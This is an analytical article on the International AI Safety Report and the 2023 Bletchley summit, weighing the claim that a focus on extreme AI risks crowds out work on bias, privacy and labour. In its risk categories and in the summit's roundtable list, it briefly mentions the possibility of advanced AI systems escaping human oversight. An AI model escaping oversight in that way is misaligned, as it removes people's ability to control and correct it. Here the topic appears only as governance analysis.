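# The International AI Safety Report and the effect of safety-first framing on AI governance agendas

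## What the report is and what the crowding-out claim says

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how to limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat to organise the work. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government also commissioned the second edition, according to the Office of the Chair of the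 International AI Safety Report, and the secretariat is based in the government's AI Security Institute.

The Report reviews evidence and recommends no policies. It is meant for officials who face what the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes fast and evidence about its harms arrives slowly, so governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The Report sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks), malfunctions (false output, loss of control over AI systems) and systemic risks such as labour market disruption.

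A review can affect priorities without recommending anything, because its writers choose what to review. The 2026 edition has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on bias, which the 2025 edition addressed. Critics of safety-first AI policy worry about such choices. They argue that a focus on severe harm from advanced systems crowds out attention to discrimination, privacy, labour, the environment and market power.

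### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as a chatbot that can draft letters, translate them and write computer programs. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. At the 2026 edition's evidence cutoff in December 2025, that meant models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released more capable models, and the term now refers to those.

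Extreme risks are possible harms on a very large scale, for instance if a novice builds a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. Present harms are those that people already suffer and researchers have documented, such as sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They would keep "existential" for human extinction. "Extreme" is wider and includes disasters that most people would survive.

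The two categories partly overlap. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and a much larger attack on power or water systems would count as extreme. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it covers both deepfake fraud and loss of control. A document can therefore put safety first and still spend many pages on present harms.

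### What "safety" means to different institutions

The Report's glossary defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This does not clearly cover the harm from a hiring program that works as its buyer wanted but rejects older applicants, since nobody has misused it and nothing has malfunctioned. Other institutions define AI safety differently.

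Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference. They collected official policy texts from the EU, the US and China for 2023 to 2025, among them the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI of 2023, and moved a window fifteen words wide across them. Two terms that fall in the same window count as neighbours. Each pair then gets a score for how much more often the terms meet than chance would predict:

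score(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they only appear together. The researchers also counted how many other terms each term connects to, which identifies the best-connected terms in each body of text.

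| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" | Among the five best-connected terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) | high risk, fundamental rights |
| US | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | risk, privacy |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | safety/security, service provider |

Guo and Zhang read the EU texts as treating AI like a product that needs a certificate before sale, where "safety" means roughly what it does in rules for machinery or medical devices. In the US texts, safety is closer to an engineering property, meaning how well a system holds up under stress. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the concept closest to it is social stability. They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the name "safety", and that agreement on the word should not be mistaken for agreement on policy.

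The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for the EU than for the US. In the EU texts, "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety", which is a solid association. In the US texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. Each window is fifteen words long, so a word used once appears in fifteen successive windows, and the US result seems to come from a single use of "robustness". The researchers also caution that what governments write in policy texts may differ from what regulators enforce.

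Fundamental rights are among the best-connected terms in the EU texts, and privacy is among them in the American ones. An institution can use "safety" throughout its documents to mean discrimination and privacy, among other things, so counting the word is a poor way to find out whether anyone has put extreme risks first. The term "systemic risk" can also mislead, because in the Report it means harm from AI's wide use across society, while in EU law it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

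### Framing, and the three levels of an agenda

Framing an issue means choosing which aspect of it to emphasize, which makes some remedies seem natural and others irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, and three officials agree on the facts. One presents the chatbot as a defective product and asks for a recall. Another presents the case as a matter of child protection and asks for age limits. The third sees it as a sign that developers cannot control what they build and asks for tests before release. Safety-first framing means presenting AI governance mainly as the prevention of severe harm from highly capable systems.

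Agenda-setting comes earlier. It is the choice of which matters an institution will deal with at all, and it shows at three levels:

- **Attention:** what the institution discusses, in summit sessions, speeches or the chapters of a report.
- **Resources:** what it pays for and staffs.
- **Rules:** what it writes into laws, codes and standards.

Public discussion of a risk can be a poor guide to what becomes law. In 2024, when warnings about existential risk were widespread in the press, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues use the episode as evidence that legislators had not stopped addressing current problems.

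Claims about crowding out often concern money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave to safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also cites OpenAI's grants for research on "superhuman" systems and the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists fund together. These examples show that alignment research attracted a lot of money. Showing that another field lost funding as a result would also require figures for spending on bias or privacy over the same years, and some reason to think that the same funders would otherwise have paid for that work.

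How much one concern crowds out another also depends on where they compete. A summit has a fixed number of hours, so a session on one subject displaces a session on another. A budget is fixed for a year but can grow the next. A parliament can pass a deepfake law and a frontier AI law in the same term, although the same few officials may draft both. Displacement therefore happens most easily in the programme of a single event, where it probably does the least damage.

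### The claim in three parts

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such complaints, which is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns corporate statements and legislation towards the future. They ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would divert anyone from present harms.

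Put to a particular institution, the crowding-out claim has three parts, and all of them must hold:

1. **Adoption.** The institution took up a safety-first framing.
2. **Loss.** Other concerns lost attention, resources or rules.
3. **Cause.** They lost ground because of the framing, and would have kept more without it.

Loss is easy to get wrong, even though it looks like the easy part to check. For example, a hypothetical annual meeting on AI policy might double in length from one year to the next.

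| Topic | Year 1 (10 hours) | Year 2 (20 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4 hours (40%) | 5 hours (25%) |
| Extreme risks | 2 hours (20%) | 11 hours (55%) |
| Everything else | 4 hours (40%) | 4 hours (20%) |

Bias drops from 40% of the programme to 25%, and a critic could fairly say that it has become a lower priority. Yet the people who work on bias have five hours instead of four, though most of the added time went to other topics. If the second meeting had stayed at ten hours, with six for extreme risks and two for bias, bias would have lost both hours and share. A critic may reply that bias should have grown in proportion to the meeting, to eight hours, and so fell three hours short. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a different claim from crowding out, which means a fall in hours. Because the two claims use different baselines, any figure for loss has to include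 its baseline.

Causation is even harder to establish. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion while existential risk was in the news, but Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. They judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, but allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data is a sensible priority for present harms but might do nothing against existential risk. Their paper does not come from a neutral source, since co-author Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Its political examples are mostly American and date from 2023 and 2024.

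### The view that worries reinforce each other

The opposing view is that concern about one danger from AI tends to raise concern about the others. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents this as common sense, arguing that a new reason to fear a technology seldom makes the old reasons less frightening. Survey experiments on members of the public by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, are consistent with this view.

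Psychologists have had this dispute about other dangers. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can worry only so much, so a new threat makes them worry less about older ones. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also describes a rival hypothesis, that worry about one subject spreads to others. The evidence is mixed. Some studies reviewed in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* found less worry and less online discussion about climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic. But Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that worry about climate change had fallen.

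However, what individuals worry about is a poor guide to how a ministry spends its budget. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument and has publicly given it up, distinguishes individuals' opinions from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thinks distraction has occurred in neither, and cites the 2023 executive order as a case where the safety and ethics camps benefited from each other even though they mostly refused to work together. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the survey result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. The blog post itself acknowledges that anyone with limited money for mitigation has to choose how to spend it.

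*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse, so work on present harms is partly work on existential risks. If that is right, governments have a reason to work on both, but that doesn't mean they do.

### Rival explanations

Even if an institution adopted a safety-first framing and bias or privacy became a lower priority there, something else may have caused the change. Four other possible causes come up often enough that they need to be checked in every case.

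One reason a concern may be missing from the report is that another forum covers it. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN scientific panel, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, including economic implications, human rights, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A concern that moves to a forum with similar staff and readers loses little. If it moves to a weaker forum, this division of labour may be how crowding out happens, so the second forum needs as close a look as the first.

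A change of government can end work on discrimination for ideological reasons unrelated to extreme risks. Economic competition can do the same when ministers decide that any regulation will drive away investment or lose them a lead over a rival country; Newsom's veto message cited the burden on California's AI companies. If crowding out were the cause, extreme risks would gain attention while other concerns lost it, whereas a new government or a race for growth is liable to weaken rules on extreme risks along with rules on bias.

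Industry lobbying is the hardest of the four to separate from the crowding-out claim, because some critics make it part of that claim. They say companies talk up distant catastrophe to escape regulation today. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives owe their influence to money and position they already had, and that tobacco and energy companies, with the same influence, played dangers down. They add that frightening legislators would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. Telling the two accounts apart requires knowing what companies asked for in a given negotiation. A firm that lobbied against both privacy rules and frontier safety rules wanted less regulation, and would have wanted it whichever risks politicians had put first.

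## The Bletchley summit of 2023 and its focus on frontier AI

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads, academics and some representatives of civil society. Before the summit opened, critics accused it of neglecting present harms. The government published its reasons, its programme and the conclusions of each session, so outsiders can check much of that accusation.

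### How the government chose the scope

The UK government, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. It then chose two kinds of risk for the summit. One was misuse, such as using a new model to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. The summit would deal mainly with frontier AI but could also cover specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. None of the summit's five official objectives mentioned bias, privacy or work.

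The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy, which it said could address them best. It wrote that it did not want to minimise these risks. It pointed to work by the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and domestically to its own white paper on AI regulation. It wanted the summit to complement this work rather than duplicate it.

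Some critics objected to the word "frontier". In July 2023 four AI companies had launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that shields existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His criticism applies to the companies' definition, because no model on the market could ever meet it. The UK's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best current ones, so it included the leading chatbots of the time but still left out most of the software that scores loan applications or matches faces.

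### The programme

The official programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), opened with four parallel roundtables on risks. The government published the roundtables' conclusions the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Roundtable | Topics in the programme | A main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biosecurity, cybersecurity | Systems such as GPT-4 make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
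| Unpredictable advances | Sudden leaps in capability, open-source models | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release |
| Loss of control | Whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
| Integration into society | Election disruption, bias, crime, online safety, global inequality | Frontier AI already threatens democracy, rights and fairness |

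Three of the four sessions therefore concerned extreme risks and one concerned harm to society. The second fits slightly less well, because a leap in capability is a source of uncertainty and not a harm, but the participants mostly discussed what dangerous abilities such a leap might bring. The programme also listed different topics for the fourth group from "democracy, rights and fairness", which is closer to what the group concluded. The programme mentions bias, but the description of the session that the government published afterwards does not. The word appears only once in the conclusions, among the problems that AI might help to solve. The group did discuss fairness and civil rights, though, so it probably discussed bias too.

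Present harms also came up in the four roundtables that followed, on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The group on national policy wanted governments to address existing risks as well as emerging ones, and the scientists warned against the concentration of power that the internet had brought. The UK government's discussion paper for delegates (2023) covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. Present harms took up one in four sessions of the risk programme, but that share understates how often people at the summit talked about them.

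The second day shifted back towards frontier AI. Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, and they agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, that many wanted to tackle current and future risks together, and that market concentration and AI's environmental impact were also raised. The summary suggests that delegates considered these subjects open for discussion, but it is weak evidence of how much time they got, because a host has an interest in presenting its event as broad.

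### The Declaration and the commissioning of the Report

The EU and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In one paragraph, they call human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

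The countries then write that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether on purpose or by accident. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. They call work on understanding these risks "especially urgent".

The Declaration's wording is fairly even-handed and includes a strong sentence on fairness and privacy, but its programme of work is on frontier safety. The countries promise to cooperate on AI risks in general through existing forums, and to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. Their agenda for frontier risks has two parts: a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and national policies that include safety tests and more transparency from developers. They also promise to support an international research network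 on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

The Report was part of that programme. On 2 November the UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) that the countries at Bletchley would support a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The list of countries now included Mexico and had 30 names, counting the EU, which is probably where the usual figure of 30 nations comes from. An Expert Advisory Panel with members from the participating countries would advise Bengio. The writers would summarise existing research, produce no new material and finish before the next summit, under detailed rules that were set later.

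The government described the review's scope as "narrowly defined", but it restricted only the class of AI system, not the risks to be covered. The writers could cover bias in a frontier model, such as a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women, but not a face recognition system that misidentifies Black suspects, however serious the harm. The commission therefore tilted the Report towards risks that the newest systems create, but let Bengio and the other writers largely choose which risks to include.

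### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*): the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British union members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. The signatories included American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

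The full text, which the TUC published, makes two complaints. First, the signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or having lenders profile them by postcode. They also cited biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses as a handful of companies gained power. Second, they called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected, while the companies that build frontier AI tried to shape the rules.

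Their demand concerned only the second complaint. They wanted a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. They did not ask for a particular law or for ministers to drop frontier risks, and they argued that dealing with today's harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The complaint about attendance is well supported. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts that most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The government wanted a small, focused discussion. Its technology secretary had met a group of civil society organisations beforehand. It also ran four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry association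 techUK, but with no union or rights group as a partner.

Whom to invite and what to discuss were separate choices, though. The government could have invited unions to a summit on misuse, or only company executives to a summit on bias. If the unions' absence later led to weaker protection for workers, the guest list would be at least as much to blame as the focus on frontier AI.

Other critics made the crowding-out claim more directly. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) quotes Lulu Shi, of Oxford's Department of Education, who called the focus on human extinction dangerous because it "leads the debate away" from existing harms such as surveillance of marginalised groups. Politicians and businesspeople were also highly critical of the frontier focus, according to a study by the consultancy Global Counsel that PoliticsHome reported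 on shortly before the summit.

### Harris's argument about the word "existential"

US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day (Harris, 2023). She accepted that AI-made biological weapons and large cyberattacks could endanger humanity and that these threats "demand global action". But she asked about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly jailed because of biased face recognition. Her last example was a democracy in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

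Harris's argument depends on two meanings of "existential". In debates about AI the word usually concerns the survival of humanity, and Harris extends it to anything that ruins one person's life. This broader definition is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares about the distinction, because losing a healthcare plan and human extinction differ greatly in scale. The argument is more convincing when applied to priorities. If governments rank risks only by their worst case, a harm that is certain, severe and limited to a few thousand people will always come second to one that might kill everyone. Those few thousand people have a claim to protection now, and governments usually have the means to provide it. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes Harris to be asking "safety for whom?", a question people tend to overlook when they talk about humanity as a whole.

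On the same day, participants in the roundtable on society used the word in the same way, calling the known risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would. The society roundtable was the only risk session not about extreme risks, and its participants used the strongest language about the present.

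### The organisers' reply

The organisers replied that a global meeting should deal with global risks. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, called misuse and loss of control "the biggest potential risk for the global community" in *What does the future of AI look like?*. Sunak argued that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over for now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about, Computer Weekly reported.

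The argument that AI risks need a global response is strongest for misuse. A government can outlaw biased loan scoring within its borders on its own, but it can do little alone about a dangerous model that a foreign company has released for anyone to download. CSIS points out that nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. The UK therefore could not have used those bodies to talk to China about AI-aided weapons.

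But the same fact counts against leaving every other issue to those bodies. For Kenya or Nigeria, leaving discrimination to the OECD meant leaving it to a body where they had no seat. They did have UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which reached more countries than any similar text, but it isn't binding. Present harms also cross borders, because companies sell hiring software and face recognition abroad and disinformation spreads between countries. The Declaration itself describes many AI risks, not only frontier ones, as "inherently international". So the reply justifies a summit on misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't establish that domestic policy is enough for the other risks.

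The dispute was over what the summit should spend its time on, as the organisers did not deny that bias was a matter of safety. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Clifford after the summit about unacceptable bias in AI, he answered, "I think it is a safety risk."

### The American order as a comparison

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the same day the open letter came out. The order dealt with extreme risks in detail, requiring companies to tell the government about their plans to train the most powerful models, their protections against theft of those models, and the results of safety tests. Until officials set better criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a pathogen.

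The order also set out eight principles for federal policy, several of which match the complaints in the open letter. Under these principles, employers should not use AI for undue surveillance of workers. Federal agencies should enforce civil rights and consumer protection law against discriminatory systems, protect people's privacy, and address the risk that dominant firms use their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors. Among the concerns that critics usually say safety crowds out, only the environment lacked its own principle.

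Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 tasks for federal bodies in the order. Twenty-three of them, or 15%, dealt with safety standards, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or weapons risks. Twenty-one concerned hiring AI specialists into government, and equity and civil rights was also among the largest groups. By this count, extreme risks did not dominate, although the researchers warn that tasks differ greatly in size.

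The deadlines were less evenly distributed. In the safety section, 90% of the tasks had one, compared with 64% in the civil rights section and 50% in each of the sections on workers and privacy. The same researchers had found that agencies carry out tasks with deadlines considerably more often. They suggest a harmless explanation for the gap, that fields like privacy need continuing work more than a single product by a set date. Even so, an overworked official will start with whatever is due first, which in this order was more often a safety task.

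Harris announced further measures during her visit, described in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). A new US AI Safety Institute would test for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance on discrimination and privacy. Draft rules for the government's own use of AI would require impact assessments and give people a way to appeal. Ten foundations committed more than $200 million to work on democracy, workers' interests and related causes. The announcement shows that an occasion devoted to frontier safety could also bring money to other concerns, although the foundations may have planned some of this spending anyway.

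Biden's order is an imperfect comparison because he could assign tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, while Sunak had two days and a limited guest list. Still, the order shows that a government can take extreme risks seriously and write rules on discrimination in the same document. Nothing about frontier AI forced the UK to choose a narrow agenda for the summit.

### Whether other work shrank

The summit meets the first part of the crowding-out test, adoption, because the government put "safety" in the event's name, chose two extreme risks as its focus, and gave them most of the risk programme.

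It is harder to show that the focus on frontier AI took time away from present harms, partly because there was no earlier summit to compare with. Present harms were the subject of one of the four risk roundtables, and many people thought they deserved more. But the government called the summit to discuss frontier AI and might not have held one without that purpose. Present harms therefore lost time at Bletchley only if the same ministers would otherwise have met to discuss them.

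Other forums were also working on these harms. According to the chair's summary, the Council of Europe was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The G7 had just published principles and a code of conduct for developers, and the OECD was about to review its own AI principles. The summary is good evidence that these forums were real and not an excuse, but it dates from November 2023, so it can't show whether officials later moved from those negotiations to frontier safety.

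Funding is a more promising place to look for evidence that the focus on frontier AI hurt other work. Sunak boasted that his government's £100 million investment in a new AI taskforce was more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. In September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Neither the investment nor the new name shows that work on bias or privacy lost money. The government also promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias, though the value of that promise depends on the staff assigned to the work.

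Even if present harms were shown to have lost attention, the summit's focus on frontier AI might not have been the cause. On the first day, Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed out that Sunak had recently praised AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters" and had ignored research on how such systems discriminate. A prime minister who wants faster fraud detection has a reason to neglect its biases whether or not he worries about human extinction.

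In the United States, a change of government did more than any summit to end work on present harms. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. He then told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation covered the reporting duties for the largest models as well as the provisions on civil rights and workers, which suggests that the work on present harms did not end because extreme risks had crowded it out.

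## How the report is written, reviewed and settled

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024, sets out detailed rules for who decides what in the Report, in 33 short paragraphs. Under these rules, Yoshua Bengio alone decides which risks to cover, which is the most important decision for the crowding-out question.

### The division of powers

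As chair, Bengio has the final say over the Report's scope, writing group members and content, including the exact wording. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The government owns the copyright but has no vote on the text. In the foreword to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

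The secretariat's role is formally administrative, but some of its tasks give it influence. It recruits the writers and advises Bengio on whom to choose and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. It also convenes the Expert Advisory Panel, collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Most of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, so employees of the government that commissioned the Report take part at every stage, though they have no formal say in the result.

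The rules gave one seat on the panel to each country at Bletchley, to the EU and to the UN, and let each choose its own member. The OECD gained a seat later. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding. Disagreements then go through four steps:

1. Panel members comment on a draft, and the secretariat collates their comments.
2. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement.
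3. If that fails, Bengio decides.
4. The members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A government's nominee can have an objection published in a note but can't force a change in the text. The rules don't provide for such a note from writers or senior advisers, who may know more about the subject than a nominee does.

### The dissent in the interim version

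The "Differing views" section of the interim version of May 2024 contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel. In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe argued that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the Report's influence on them.

In the second note, Seoighe asked for future versions to assess what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to explain how regulation could reduce those risks. He also wanted the Report to cover human rights assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system might affect people's rights before anyone builds it. He called their absence a "significant omission".

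The second note resembles critics' complaints about Bletchley, but it came from a government nominee inside the process. It only partly supports the crowding-out claim, because Seoighe asked for additions and did not object to the space given to extreme risks. The interim version already had sections on bias, privacy and the environment.

Neither later edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents, although a dissent could still appear in a footnote. The panel may have agreed on the text, or members may have preferred to settle their differences in private. A printed dissent carries its author's name and country, which could discourage an official who does not want to embarrass the host government.

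It is also unclear how firmly the dissent rule still applies. The UK government wrote the 2024 rules only for the two versions of the first report, and called for a review before any further report. Its web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the right to dissent in July 2025, and the only change listed there by then was a new list of panel members. The second edition therefore probably went ahead under rules written for the first.

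Since October 2025, the Report's publications have also described the panel as giving "technical feedback only". Seoighe's complaint was about tone, which is not really a technical matter. But the phrase may just be a disclaimer, because it is followed by a statement that the panel does not endorse any particular policy.

Bengio's power over scope can also benefit the subjects that critics worry about. In a note at the end of the interim version, he named two topics that deserved more space in the next one: the environmental impact of AI and the "AI divide", meaning unequal access to its benefits. The environment section grew from at most two pages to about eleven in the January 2025 edition. Its share of the main text at least doubled, even though the main text grew from about 83 pages to 214. Bengio chaired both versions, and both were framed as reviews of AI safety, so at least in this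 period, a safety-first framing did not stop the Report from expanding its coverage of a neglected concern.

### Sources, disagreement and policy advice

The rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because AI research moves too fast for the writers to wait for review. Sources must still be "high-quality", which the rules don't define, and the writers must acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They must also be open about where the evidence comes from and about contributors' interests. The interim version, for instance, notes that one senior adviser left for the US AI Safety Institute and another for Meta.

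The interim report puts an asterisk next to references published by an AI company, and next to preprints (papers released before peer review) with at least half of their authors at AI companies. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks. It lists twelve examples of language systems, and eleven of the twelve references for them have one. This is hard to avoid, since developers know most about their own models. Readers who suspect companies of exaggerating what their products can do can at least see which claims depend on company sources.

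The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The interim version does this in its discussion of fairness. Some researchers cite mathematical results suggesting that a system can't meet every reasonable definition of fairness at once. For example, a bank that approves the same share of loans in two groups may have to treat two applicants with similar finances differently. Other researchers reply that in practice a system can often come close to meeting several definitions without losing much accuracy. The writers conclude that no existing measure removes all bias, but that developers can keep reducing it.

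This approach tells readers that experts disagree, but often not how many are on each side. The interim version reports that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Such wording could make a fringe view look the same as a majority view. This matters most for extreme risks, because policymakers have few past cases to go by and depend more on expert opinion.

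The last principle is that reports "will be neutral on policy issues" and make no policy recommendations. The interim report comes close to making one in its conclusion, which argues that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to "put resources into understanding and addressing these risks". A finance minister could fairly read that as a recommendation. But the conclusion did not favour extreme risks, since it covered scams and biased output as well as terrorism and loss of control.

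Bengio gives opinions on policy outside the Report. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview about the 2026 edition, he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest. Separating the two roles is proper, but readers who know his views may not do so, particularly when one person makes the final decisions on the text.

### The review of the 2026 edition

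A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers then combined the drafts into one text, which went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writing team and Bengio considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which sounds more collective than the 2024 rules. But they also give the chair ultimate responsibility, so Bengio probably kept the final say. Either way, no reviewer could veto a passage. The rules don't require the secretariat to publish reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders have no guaranteed way to learn which of the reviewers' requests were rejected. An appendix of dissents would give them only part of this information, and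 only for the panel.

Bengio excluded companies from reviewing the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, and he took comments from only a few civil society groups because time was short. He then invited both to submit evidence for the full report, reasoning that companies had driven most of the recent advances and had also published research on the risks. The contributor list in Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, includes 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations. Developers can therefore comment on chapters about their own products, but neither they nor the civil society groups have a vote.

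### The timeline and the two Key Updates

The original plan was to publish one version in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The second version came out late, on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

| Publication | Date | People | Outside organisations named as reviewing or commenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim version | May 2024 | 75 experts | 5 |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 experts | 33 |
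| First Key Update | October 2025 | 18 writers | none |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 13 writers | none |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 48 |

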